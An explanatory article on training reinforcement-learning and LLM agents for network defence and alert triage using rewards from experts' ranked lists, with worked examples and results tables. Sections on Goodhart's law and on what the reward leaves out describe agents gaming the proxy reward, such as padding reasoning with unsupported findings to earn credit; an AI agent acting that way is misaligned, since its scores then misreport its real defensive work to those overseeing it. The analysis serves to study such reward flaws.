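# Rewarding reinforcement-learning agents for following an expert's ranked list of actions

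## Reinforcement learning, expert advice and simulated network defence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have tried the method on network defence, where an agent has to notice an intruder and drive them out before they reach something important. A defender can act badly for a long while before anything visibly goes wrong, so some researchers add a second source of reward. An expert, today often a large language model (LLM), ranks recommended actions, or findings worth looking for, and the agent receives extra reward when its own choice ranks high on that list. This gives the agent frequent feedback, but it also rewards the agent for agreeing with an expert that may be wrong.

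### One defender, one alert

In a simple example, a defender protects a single server. The *state* is the server's true condition. It might be clean, or an intruder might have an ordinary user account or root access, which means full administrative control. The defender never sees the state directly. It gets an *observation*, here an alert on the server, which might come from an intruder or from harmless activity that looks suspicious. It then picks an *action*. Analysing the server takes time but yields better information. Removing the intruder's process causes little disruption but fails against an intruder with root access. Restoring the server to a known good condition works in either case but interrupts whoever is using it. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into choices, in practice by giving each action a probability.

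Now suppose that an intruder with root access costs the defender one point per step, and that a restoration costs one point, once. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the value used in *Ask the Expert* (2026) by Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, an intruder who stays for ten steps incurs a penalty of 9.56 points, against 1 for an immediate restoration. On a desktop machine, where the penalty might be only a tenth of a point per step, ten steps come to 0.96, so restoring is very slightly worse unless the intruder would have used the desktop to reach other machines. If the alert was false, restoring achieves nothing. The right action depends on facts the defender cannot see and on events that have not happened yet,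 so training can only look for the policy with the highest average return.

### Late penalties for the whole network

In a network of a dozen machines, an intruder might break into a desktop at step 10 while the defending agent is analysing the wrong host. The intruder gains root access, moves into the next part of the network, and at step 30 disrupts the machine that everything else depends on. The agent then receives a large penalty, but it has taken twenty further actions since the break-in, most of them irrelevant. The penalty is a single number for the whole network, so the agent can't tell from it that the mistake happened at step 10. It needs many such episodes before average results distinguish the harmful choice from others made around the same time.

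In the simulators below, the agent receives a reward at every step. Martinez and colleagues call this reward dense but tactically weak, because it tracks the general health of the network and gives little information about any one action. They add that an untrained agent exploring at random can do real damage to ordinary users before it finds sensible behaviour.

One remedy is a *shaping bonus*, which is extra reward that the designer adds to the *environment reward* during training. For example, the designer might give a small bonus whenever the defender analyses a host that has just raised an alert, so the agent gets a hint at step 10 instead of step 30. A bonus can do harm by changing which policies are best. One form, potential-based shaping, provably avoids this, but most others carry no such guarantee.

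An *advisor* decides which actions deserve the bonus. It can be a human, a script, another trained agent or an LLM. Its list can also have a rank weight for each position, so that the agent gets a larger bonus for following the top recommendation than the fifth. Martinez and colleagues consider an LLM an attractive advisor for training but a poor one for live defence, because it answers slowly and defenders may not want to trust an outside model inside their network. The team discards the LLM once training ends and deploys only the policy.

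### CybORG and the CAGE Challenges

Letting a half-trained agent restore machines on a working network would be risky, so this research is done in simulators. The most relevant one here is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which hosts a series of public competitions called the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge in detail. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), the first challenge has the same network layout.

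That layout has 13 hosts in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet holds five user machines, the second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own host, and the third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps a factory running. The attacker begins every episode with root access on one user machine, User0, and the defender cannot evict the attacker from it. To get further, the attacker has to discover hosts, identify their services, exploit a weakness, escalate to root access, and then carry out an action called Impact on the operational server.

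The simulation uses two scripted attackers. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without this knowledge and sweeps each subnet, trying to gain root access on every host before moving on. A third script does nothing, to check that the defender can leave a quiet network alone. Simulated ordinary users also generate false alarms.

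CAGE 1 gives the defender 54 actions. Sleep and Monitor take no target, while Analyse, Remove, Restore and Misinform (which sets up a decoy service) can each be applied to any of the 13 hosts. CAGE 2 splits Misinform into a separate action for each type of decoy. Kiely and colleagues name eight types, so there are eleven targeted actions for each of the 13 hosts, which with Sleep and Monitor makes 145 actions in total. The competition ran episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and Martinez and colleagues use 100 in their experiments.

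The CAGE 2 reward is a formula that the simulator applies at every step:

reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

H and S count the hosts and the servers on which the attacker has root access, B is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker has just succeeded with Impact. The "− 1" excuses the defender for User0. Item by item:

| Event during a step | Reward |
|---|---|
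| Attacker has root access on an ordinary host, other than User0 | −0.1 per host |
| Attacker has root access on a server | −1 per server |
| Defender uses Restore | −1 |
| Attacker succeeds with Impact on the operational server | −10 |

The best possible score is therefore 0. For a sense of scale, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, reproduce the organisers' baseline totals for 100-step episodes:

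| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |
| Acts at random | −726.9 | −566.4 |
| Uses only Restore | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | −30.2 | −22.2 |

An agent that does nothing loses about 11 points per step against B-line, roughly as expected if the operational server takes a hit on nearly every step. The three entries that Kiely and colleagues list first scored between −11 and −14 against B-line and between −16 and −20 against Meander. Totals from CAGE 1 are closer to zero. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports averages of −8.1 and −4.6 for the winning entry. A five-point gap between two trained agents is therefore large near the top of the scale, though trivial near the bottom.

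These scores should be interpreted with some care because the CAGE 2 simulator has bugs that affect what an agent learns. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report in *CybORG++* that only some types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a lost host, that the defender's observations on certain hosts often miss successful attacks, and that some decoys do not work as described. They released a repaired version and a much faster reimplementation, MiniCAGE.

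Even without bugs, the reward reflects somebody's judgement about what matters, such as that one restoration should be penalised exactly as much as one step with a lost server. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested this by training MiniCAGE agents against B-line on a much cruder reward that gave one point for each step on which no host was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet. Agents trained on the crude reward had an average of 1.29 compromised hosts per step, compared with 1.41 for those trained on the standard reward. The agents trained on the standard reward protected the operational server better (0.03 successful Impacts per episode against 0.28), but they left the attacker with far more root access on the enterprise servers.

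This is decent evidence that the choice of reward changes the kind of defence an agent learns, but weaker evidence that the standard reward is bad. The agents that Bates and colleagues trained on the standard reward used Restore about 86 times in 100 steps. Each use loses one point, which would put these agents far below the organisers' own PPO baseline, so the comparison may be with poorly trained agents.

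### Alert triage

The second task is to decide which security alerts deserve attention, rather than to fight off an attacker. A security operations centre receives a stream of alerts, most of them harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tier of this work, where an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an expert's time, but closing a real one is worse, because nobody may look at it again and the attack continues.

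LLM agents are not yet reliable at this by default. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs and gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, to five common designs of LLM agent that could search the logs for evidence. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents were especially prone to close an alert when their searches found nothing, even though they may have looked in the wrong place. A more structured arrangement of several agents using the same underlying model missed 3.1%. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning in one scenario, but performance clearly depends a good deal on what the agent chooses to look for.

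In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) try to train an agent to make that choice for alerts about distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The hidden state is what happened on the network. The observations are the alert and the evidence found so far, and an action is either the next forensic question or a final verdict. Here the environment's feedback really is scarce. A dataset may record whether the verdict was correct, but usually not whether it was useful to ask if another compromised machine had contacted this one. Running every candidate investigation to its end also takes a lot of resources. Zloof and colleagues have LLMs draw up a ranked list of findings for each point in an investigation, and they reward a question based on the findings it targets, without running it.

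### From rewards to a changed policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the most common algorithm among the CAGE 2 entries, and Martinez and colleagues use it too. The agent first plays a batch of steps with its current policy, 2,048 in their set-up. A second network, the value network, estimates the return to expect from each observation. An action's *advantage* is how much better the result was than that estimate. PPO raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the rest, within a limit that keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. With their clip range of 0.2, if an action with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in that update doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. Martinez and colleagues add the shaping bonus before PPO computes the advantages, so the algorithm treats reward for matching the advisor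 the same as reward for a healthier computer network.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zloof and colleagues use, doesn't need the value network. The agent produces several candidate actions for the same situation, and each gets a reward. GRPO calculates each candidate's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four candidate questions with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the policy shifts towards the first two. This suits triage because questions can be compared long before anyone knows the verdict. However, rewards of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 produce the same four advantages. Zloof and colleagues acknowledge that the method can amplify small differences between near-identical candidates, so a slight quirk in how the list scores them can change the policy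 as much as a real difference in quality.

### Defending or agreeing

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. A bonus for following advice makes agreement with the advisor a target. The advisor then becomes a *proxy expert*, meaning that the agent is rewarded for following its recommendations rather than for the results they are supposed to bring about. An agent trained this way may therefore learn to agree with the advisor without learning to defend the network.

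An agent can follow the expert's ranking closely and still defend the network badly. In the single-server example, an advisor that always ranked restoration first would cause the agent to be rewarded for wiping the machine at every false alarm. An agent can also depart from the ranking and defend well, because more than one strategy works. Kiely and colleagues compared the leading CAGE 2 entries and found that two relied heavily on decoys while another mostly analysed hosts and removed the intruder early, yet all three scored about equally well. An advisor who favoured decoys would have ranked the third agent's choices low, even though its network was no less safe.

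## How a ranked list becomes a graded reward

Before an expert's ranked list can train an agent, a designer has to turn it into a numeric reward. The designer decides who proposes the entries, who orders them, how to combine conflicting orders, how much reward each position earns, and how to tell whether the agent's choice matches an entry. Zloof and colleagues describe the whole conversion for alert triage in a method they call I2C-GRPO, where I2C stands for Insight Importance Checklist.

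### Proposing the entries

The list has to fit the situation the agent is in, so Zloof's team first collected situations. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, investigate a set of training alerts and cut each investigation off at every point where the model had to choose a next step. This gave them 1,536 unfinished investigations. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed several next steps. A proposal could be a question, such as which hosts had communicated with the suspicious one, or a decision to stop and give a verdict.

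Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then split the proposals into findings and merged duplicates. A finding is a single statement about the case, for example that a host the attacker already controlled contacted this machine. The list ranks these findings, but the agent chooses questions.

In CybORG the defender picks from a fixed set of actions, so an advisor can rank the actions themselves. A triage agent can ask anything in plain English. Two differently worded questions may target the same evidence, and one question may target several pieces of evidence at once. A list of findings handles both cases, but it includes only findings that the three models generated. The agent gets no credit for a question that targets none of them, even if it is the most useful question in the investigation.

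### Merging orders that disagree

Three models order the findings by their importance to the investigation at that point: DeepSeek-V4-Pro again, Kimi K2.7 Code and Qwen3.7-Max. Each one ranks the complete list. The team then averages the three positions of each finding and sorts by that mean rank. Here is an invented example with four findings:

| Finding | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Ranker 3 | Mean rank | Borda points |
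|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 1 |

The last column shows each finding's score under the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ranker gives a finding one point for every finding ranked below it. With K findings, this score equals the number of rankers times (K − mean rank), so ordering findings from highest to lowest Borda score gives the same result as ordering them from lowest to highest mean rank.

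Averaging reduces the effect of one ranker's odd judgement but does not remove it. If Ranker 3 had ordered the findings B, C, A, D, then A and B would tie at an average rank of 1.67, even though the other two rankers put A first. The team breaks such ties at random. Because they build each list once, before training, whichever finding is placed first keeps the larger weight throughout training. Under the team's squared weights, first place on a list of four gets 0.53 and second place gets 0.30, whereas averaging those two weights would give each finding 0.42. Zloof and colleagues acknowledge this arbitrariness as a limitation, but they did not measure how often ties occur.

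Two other merging rules would put A first in the tied example. The median rank ignores a single outlying ranker, and Kemeny's method picks the order that contradicts the fewest of the rankers' pairwise judgements. The team did not compare merging rules, so nobody knows how much the top of their lists depends on this choice.

### From positions to weights

A ranking shows which finding matters more, but not how much more. The top finding might be ten times as useful as the next one or barely more useful, and the list would look the same. The designer has to decide the size of these gaps by choosing rank weights.

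For a list of K entries, Zloof and colleagues give position k the weight (K + 1 − k) to the power z. The reward for a candidate question is the share of the total weight that it captures:

reward from the list = (sum of (K + 1 − k)^z over the matched entries) / (sum of (K + 1 − k)^z over all K entries)

A larger z moves more of the reward to the top of the list. With z = 0, every entry counts equally. For a list of four, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 with z = 1, and 16, 9, 4 and 1 with z = 2, which the team chose.

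The weight for position k in the list can also be the reciprocal rank, 1/k, or a logarithmic discount, 1/log₂(k + 1), which falls more slowly. Decision analysts also use rank-order centroid weights, because they often have to weigh criteria that people can rank but cannot put numbers on. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) gives the weight for position k in a list of K items as (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K) / K.

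The choice can reverse which of two questions earns more. In a made-up illustration by Zloof's team, one candidate question matches entries 1 and 3 on a list of four, and another matches entries 2, 3 and 4. The table extends their comparison to the other schemes:

| Scheme | Weights for positions 1 to 4 | Share of total for position 1 | Reward for matching 1 and 3 | Reward for matching 2, 3 and 4 |
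|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (z = 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear (z = 1) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared (z = 2) | 16, 9, 4, 1 | 53% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 48% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic discount | 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 | 39% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.52, 0.27, 0.15, 0.06 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Equal weights favor questions that match many entries on the list, while squared weights favor questions that match the top entry. On a four-entry list, squared weights make the top finding worth more than the other three combined. Linear weights happen to give these two questions the same score, while the logarithmic discount scores the one with three matches very slightly higher.

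The top finding's share of the total also depends on the length of the list. On a list of ten, it has 26% under squared weights and 34% under reciprocal-rank weights, so the reciprocal scheme is more top-heavy at this length. The team's lists vary in length between situations. Under squared weights, matching only the top finding therefore earns about twice as much on a list of four as on a list of ten, regardless of the finding's importance.

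### Rank rewards outside security

Researchers working on search and recommendation use similar rewards, but their rankings sometimes come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to recommend films in conversation. A film that the user liked earns 1 if the model lists it first, 0.63 if second, 0.50 if third and so on. This discount depends on the model's own ordering, while users' feedback determines which films count as good. A version that drops the discount and credits each position only for its own film did slightly better on all three model sizes. On the largest, a standard ranking score for the top 20 films, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.124 to 0.128.

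In *SAGE*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) used reciprocal rank to reward a model for rewriting search queries. They gave the model five rewriting strategies and scored each rewrite by how well a search engine did with it. They ranked the strategies by average score within the batch and divided each rewrite's score by its strategy's rank, so a rewrite that scored 0.8 with the second-best strategy earned 0.4. Compared with using the plain score, this raised retrieval quality from 0.378 to 0.397 on one benchmark and from 0.689 to 0.696 on another. If a strategy stops working, its rank falls in the next batch, whereas an expert's list for alert triage has no such correction.

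The method most similar to I2C-GRPO is *Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for web research agents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 ranked four candidate next actions at each of 29,866 decision points, and the researchers merged the rankings by Borda count. They used the merged ranking to reward a separate model rather than the acting agent. This model writes a rubric, a short list of criteria for a good next step, which is then used to score the four actions. Its reward is based on Spearman's rank correlation between the resulting order and the experts' order, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two actions lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so this reward puts no special emphasis on the top of the list.

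Kang and colleagues also tested rubrics from a model they had not trained to write them. On a benchmark of scientific questions, the agent scored 72.76 without rubrics, 72.44 with rubrics from the untrained model, and 74.80 with rubrics from the trained one. The 0.32-point drop is too small to show that the untrained model's rubrics did harm, especially with only about 100 questions and an LLM as the judge. The results do suggest that plausible advice from a capable model can be useless until someone has checked it.

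### Matching a question to the list

During training, the triage agent writes eight candidate next steps for each unfinished investigation. Each candidate consists of reasoning followed by a question or a verdict. Gemma 4 31B IT, an open model from Google, extracts the findings that each candidate states or targets. The same model then checks whether any of those findings matches each entry on the ranked list, and a partial match earns no credit.

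Zloof and colleagues had earlier asked an LLM judge to grade each candidate's investigative value directly. They abandoned this because the grades were poorly calibrated and depended too much on phrasing. They found the model more reliable at the narrower task of deciding whether two statements describe the same finding.

The reliability of the matching depends heavily on the model that does it. The team had each of four models match 100 saved responses to their lists 20 times. They measured agreement as the number of findings that two attempts both matched, divided by the number that at least one of them matched. Gemma averaged 0.918, and the others 0.678, 0.670 and 0.434. A model can score high on this measure and still match incorrectly, because it measures only consistency. Even with Gemma, rewards for the same response had an average standard deviation of 0.053. If all eight candidates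 ask essentially the same question, matching errors may account for most of the difference in their rewards, and GRPO then amplifies those errors.

Two bonuses complete the reward. A candidate earns 0.05 for using the required format and 0.2 for asking a question instead of giving a verdict. The team describes both as deliberately small next to the list reward, which runs from 0 to 1. But on a list of ten with squared weights, matching the third-ranked finding earns only 0.17, less than the bonus for asking any question. The question bonus cancels out when all eight candidates ask questions, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. When some give a verdict, it pushes the agent quite strongly towards asking more questions.

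Since training never runs the questions, the agent makes a single choice, receives a reward, and moves on to another unfinished investigation. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. It avoids delayed rewards, but the later consequences of a question can't affect the training.

### The alert-triage experiment

The team's agent is Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that is small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. The training data came from DARPA 2000, a recorded exercise in which an attacker scans a simulated air force base, breaks into machines, installs attack software on them and launches a denial-of-service attack. The recording yields 770 alerts, of which the team kept 154 for validation.

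The main test used 1,400 alerts from a separate dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. An attack produced 400 of them, and the other 1,000 were harmless. The agent ran complete investigations with three other agents that stayed the same throughout. One gathers the initial context, another answers questions from the recorded traffic, and a third can reject a verdict that the evidence doesn't support. The team trained each version three times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

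The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real attacks that it catches). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the agent labels as attacks.

| Triage agent | F1 | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights (z = 2) | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 4.9% |
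| Linear weights (z = 1) | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 7.5% |
| Equal weights (z = 0) | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 7.3% |
| Squared weights, random order | 0.795 | 0.788 | 0.802 | 7.8% |
| Squared weights, no question bonus | 0.769 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 16% |
| Squared weights, reversed order | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.762 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, without training | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.650 | 16.4% |
| Direct imitation of the proposing models | 0.609 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 13.0% |
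| Bonuses only, no list reward | 0.308 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, without training | 0.236 | 0.455 | 0.159 | 96.3% |

The false-positive rates of 16% and 70% are derived from the recall and precision beside them, the same way Zloof and colleagues derived the other rates. For comparison, calling every alert an attack would score 0.444.

Training with the list reward clearly improved the small model. Before training, it raised the alarm on nearly every harmless alert and missed more than half of the real ones. Afterward, it did well ahead of GPT-5-mini and far better than a version trained by direct imitation, which learned to copy the proposing models' next steps. The team suggests that copying does not teach a small model when to keep investigating. That may be right, but every version trained for one pass over the data at the same learning rate, and those settings may not suit imitation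 as well as they suit GRPO.

### How much the ranking contributed

Removing the list reward lowers the score from 0.869 to 0.308. Only the bonuses for format and for asking questions remain, so the agent learns to ask questions regardless of what they are about. Its investigations averaged 4.5 steps, the longest of any version for which the team reports a length. As Zloof and colleagues point out, this shows that the agent needs some reward that distinguishes good questions from bad ones. The comparison doesn't test whether that reward has to come from this list.

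Better evidence comes from versions that kept an informative reward but changed its source. An existing method, in which an LLM judge scores each response against a checklist written for the instruction, reached 0.679. A version in which an LLM judge simply scored each action reached 0.734, and one that weighted the experts' findings equally reached 0.810. The content of the list therefore seems to matter, although these methods also differ in how they score a response.

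The effect of the order is easier to isolate, because the team could change the order without changing the findings. In the random version, they shuffled each list afresh at every training step. Over many steps this gives every finding the same average weight, so the result, 0.795, is close to that for equal weights, as expected. Compared with equal weights, the experts' order raises the result by 0.059 and the reversed order lowers it by 0.061. If the order were noise, reversing it should make no difference, so the experts evidently know something about which findings matter.

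Still, the order accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. An agent trained on reversed lists, with the highest reward for the finding the experts thought least important, scored 0.749 and beat both GPT-5-mini and direct imitation. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding the agent for looking for any relevant evidence.

The bonus for asking a question, a fixed 0.2 that involves no expert judgement about the case, also mattered more than the weighting scheme. Removing it lowered the score by 0.100 and roughly tripled the false-positive rate, while recall rose slightly. This was the largest difference in false positives between versions with a list reward. Without the bonus, the agent has less reason to continue, so it apparently stops early and calls more harmless alerts attacks.

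Squared weights probably do improve F1 over equal weights, but the evidence that they reduce false positives is weaker. Linear weights did not reduce false positives compared with equal weights (7.5% against 7.3%), so the only evidence comes from three training runs with squared weights (z = 2). Precision varied much more across those runs, with a standard deviation of 0.061, against 0.004 for equal weights. A run with precision one standard deviation below the average and typical recall would have a false-positive rate of about 7.8%, worse than with equal weights. The team treats this comparison as descriptive and did not test any value of z above 2.

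It is also unclear whether three proposing models are better than one. Lists built only from GPT-5.5's proposals led to a score of 0.855, compared with 0.838 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.825 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using all three models raised the score by 0.014 over GPT-5.5 alone, less than the three-model version's standard deviation of 0.022 between seeds. A single model also contributes fewer proposals, so its lists may be shorter, which could explain the gap without any benefit from diversity.

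### How far the test scores carry

The squared-weight agent scored even higher, at 0.896, on the 154 validation alerts from DARPA 2000, but that figure is less trustworthy. The alerts come from the same attack as the training data, and only 30 are malicious, so each one changes recall by more than three percentage points. The exercise is also so well documented online that the models that produced the lists may have drawn on memorised descriptions of it.

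The main test avoids these problems but has others. Its attack is largely a single flood of web requests, simpler than the campaign in the training data. Each alert also includes the name of the detection rule that triggered it, and the team did not check how well these names alone separate attacks from harmless traffic. If they do so well, an agent could score highly without asking good questions. The rule names were the same for every version, so this could inflate all the scores but would not easily explain the differences between versions.

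The mix of alerts is unrealistic too. Attacks make up 29% of the test set, far more than in a working security operations centre. Zloof and colleagues calculate that if 1% of alerts were attacks, about 15% of the trained agent's alarms would be real, compared with 10% for equal weights and 4.5% for GPT-5-mini. This is a useful improvement, but most escalated alerts would still be harmless.

### Repeatability of the rankings

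Squared weights only make sense if the top of the list is stable. To test this, the team had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rank each of 100 training lists 20 times, shuffling the entries before every attempt. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W averaged 0.692, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.68 between two typical attempts. That is slightly more disagreement than swapping two neighbours on a list of four would produce.

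That is moderate consistency for one model repeating the same task. The team did not test how far the three rankers agree with one another. The measure also averages over the whole list, and the team did not measure the stability of the top positions separately. Disagreement about the bottom entries hardly affects the reward, but disagreement about first and second place could make the same finding on a list of four worth 0.53 on one attempt and 0.30 on another. Averaging three rankers should help, and the difference between the true and the reversed order shows that the rankings still carry a good deal of signal.

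### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on which finding a question targets, not on the evidence it retrieves. A question can target the top finding on the list and still retrieve nothing, perhaps because its wording is too vague for the agent that searches the traffic. Zloof and colleagues have not shown that questions with higher rewards retrieve more evidence, but they propose running a sample of the training questions to find out. This matters because Tsegai and colleagues found that LLM agents are prone to close an alert when their searches return nothing.

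The reward does not depend on the final verdict either. A candidate that stops and calls an attack harmless earns the same as one that stops and identifies the attack, provided their reasoning matches the same findings. The reward also treats a missed attack and a false alarm alike. The better verdicts in the test must therefore be an indirect effect of the training, and the team did not test separately whether the agent had become better at asking questions or at judging the answers. The reward does not penalize further questions, and its only influence on when the agent stops is a constant push to continue.

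The reward does not penalise unsupported findings. Gemma extracts findings from the candidate's reasoning as well as from its question, so an agent can earn credit by asserting something before there is any evidence for it. An agent that listed every suspicion it could think of in its reasoning would match more entries. A candidate that mentioned all four findings on a list of four would earn the full 1.0 whatever it asked. Training could therefore lead to over-optimisation, improving the score without improving the investigation. The good test results suggest that this did not become serious in one pass over the data. But the team did not track the number of findings per candidate or the length of the reasoning during training, so they cannot tell whether it had begun.

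The training situations came from GPT-5-mini's investigations, but the finished agent has to work with the results of its own earlier questions. If it asks something early that GPT-5-mini never would, it may reach a situation unlike any in its training. The team did not break down the results by how far an investigation had gone, which might have revealed this problem.

Nobody has measured how well the advisors triage alerts. Human analysts did not review the ranked lists, and the team did not run Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 as triage agents on the test alerts. If GPT-5.5 would score 0.95 on those alerts, the small model has learned only part of its advisors' skill, but if GPT-5.5 would score 0.80, the small model already outperforms it, and closer agreement with the list could start to make the agent worse.

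## Paying a small bonus for recommended actions in network defence

Martinez and colleagues give expert advice a smaller role in network defence than it had in the alert-triage experiment, where the expert's list supplied almost all of the reward. Their method, Ask the Expert, trains a PPO agent on the ordinary CAGE reward and adds at most 0.01 to a step's reward when the agent's action matches an LLM's advice. The simulator still penalises the agent for every server it loses, so these penalties can counteract bad advice. The advisor is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and its advice becomes a very short ranked list for each host.

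### One training cycle

Each cycle begins with a rollout, which is one PPO batch of about twenty episodes. After each step, a fixed piece of code reads an itemised breakdown of the reward and sorts the hosts into compromised and clean. It then compares the compromised hosts with those from the previous step, and counts the step as a hard state if the attacker has compromised a new host. If the attacker compromises several new hosts in one step, the method uses only the first.

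The code stores each hard state along with the agent's action, the reward and the change in reward since the previous step. The store holds 200 entries and drops the oldest to make room for new ones.

The code first queries the LLM after 20 rollouts, then every 10 rollouts. With one copy of the simulator, a run of 300,000 steps includes 13 queries. For each query, the code picks up to 20 recent hard states, starting with those where the reward fell most. It allows at most three per host, so a prompt with 20 states covers at least seven hosts. The prompt gives the agent's action in each state and labels the change in reward as worse, the same or better. It also lists the LLM's earlier suggestions and how the agent performed after them.

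Both kinds of feedback are rough. Restoring a desktop loses 1 point immediately and saves only 0.1 per step, so a sensible restoration can be labelled "worse". The record of earlier suggestions uses the average reward of a whole rollout, which tends to rise during PPO training anyway, so a useless suggestion may well look successful.

The LLM outputs one action per host. In CAGE 2 it can choose only Analyse, Remove or Restore, while in CAGE 1 it can also choose to set up a decoy. A parser rejects anything else. The CAGE 2 agent can still set up decoys but never earns a bonus for one. This gap is notable because, as Kiely and colleagues point out, a decoy takes the defender one step to set up and usually delays the attacker by at least two.

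The method then expands each recommendation into tiers. The recommended action gets a weight of 1.0, and related actions on the same host get less:

| Status of the host | Recommended action | Restore | Remove | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM has given advice on it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Newly compromised, but missing from the LLM's latest answer | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| No current advice | – | 0.1 | 0.05 | – |

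New advice for one host does not replace earlier advice for other hosts. Advice for a host expires after a fixed number of rollouts, and the host then returns to the weak default tiers in the last row. Martinez and colleagues do not specify the number of rollouts.

These tiers affect training only after a rollout ends. For each hard state, the code checks whether the agent's action appears in the tiers for the newly compromised host and, if it does, adds 0.01 times the tier weight to the logged reward. PPO then calculates the advantages and updates the policy.

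### A single step in numbers

Suppose that in CAGE 2 the attacker already has root access on User0 and one other user machine. It now gains root access on an enterprise server, and will still have it at the end of the step whatever the defender does. User0 carries no penalty, so the reward is −1.1, made up of −0.1 for the other user machine and −1 for the server. Using Restore would subtract another 1. Suppose also that the LLM currently recommends Remove for this server.

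| Agent's action | Environment reward | Tier weight | Bonus | Logged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on the server | −1.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| Restore on the server | −2.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | −2.095 |
| Analyse on the server | −1.1 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | −1.0985 |
| Monitor | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The advice in this example is bad because Remove fails against an intruder with root access, yet the agent still earns the full bonus for choosing it. But the bonus for Remove is only 0.005 points larger than the bonus for Restore, while a lost server reduces the reward by 1 point at every step. If PPO learns from rewards in these units, the environment reward should easily outweigh the bonus.

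The bonus is also oddly timed. In the algorithm Martinez and colleagues printed, the code detects a new compromise only after the agent has chosen its action and the simulator has run the step, so the bonus goes to the action already chosen. The agent's response on the next step earns no bonus unless another host is compromised during that step. The printed order may just be a mistake, but if the team's code follows it, the method rewards the agent for already working on a host when the attacker compromises it, even though the advice is about what to do afterwards.

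### Faster learning in all four settings

The team tested the method in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 against both scripted attackers. They compared it with plain PPO and with a potential-based bonus that rewards the agent when a threat score calculated from its observations falls. They tried this bonus at three strengths, and the last column gives the best of the three at each point. Scores closer to zero are better.

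| Setting | Training steps | Ask the Expert | Plain PPO | Best potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | 50,000 | −86.7 | −122.9 | – |
| CAGE 1, B-line | 75,000 | −59.6 | −80.5 | – |
| CAGE 1, B-line | 300,000 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 100,000 | −27.9 | −36.8 | −93.8 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 300,000 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
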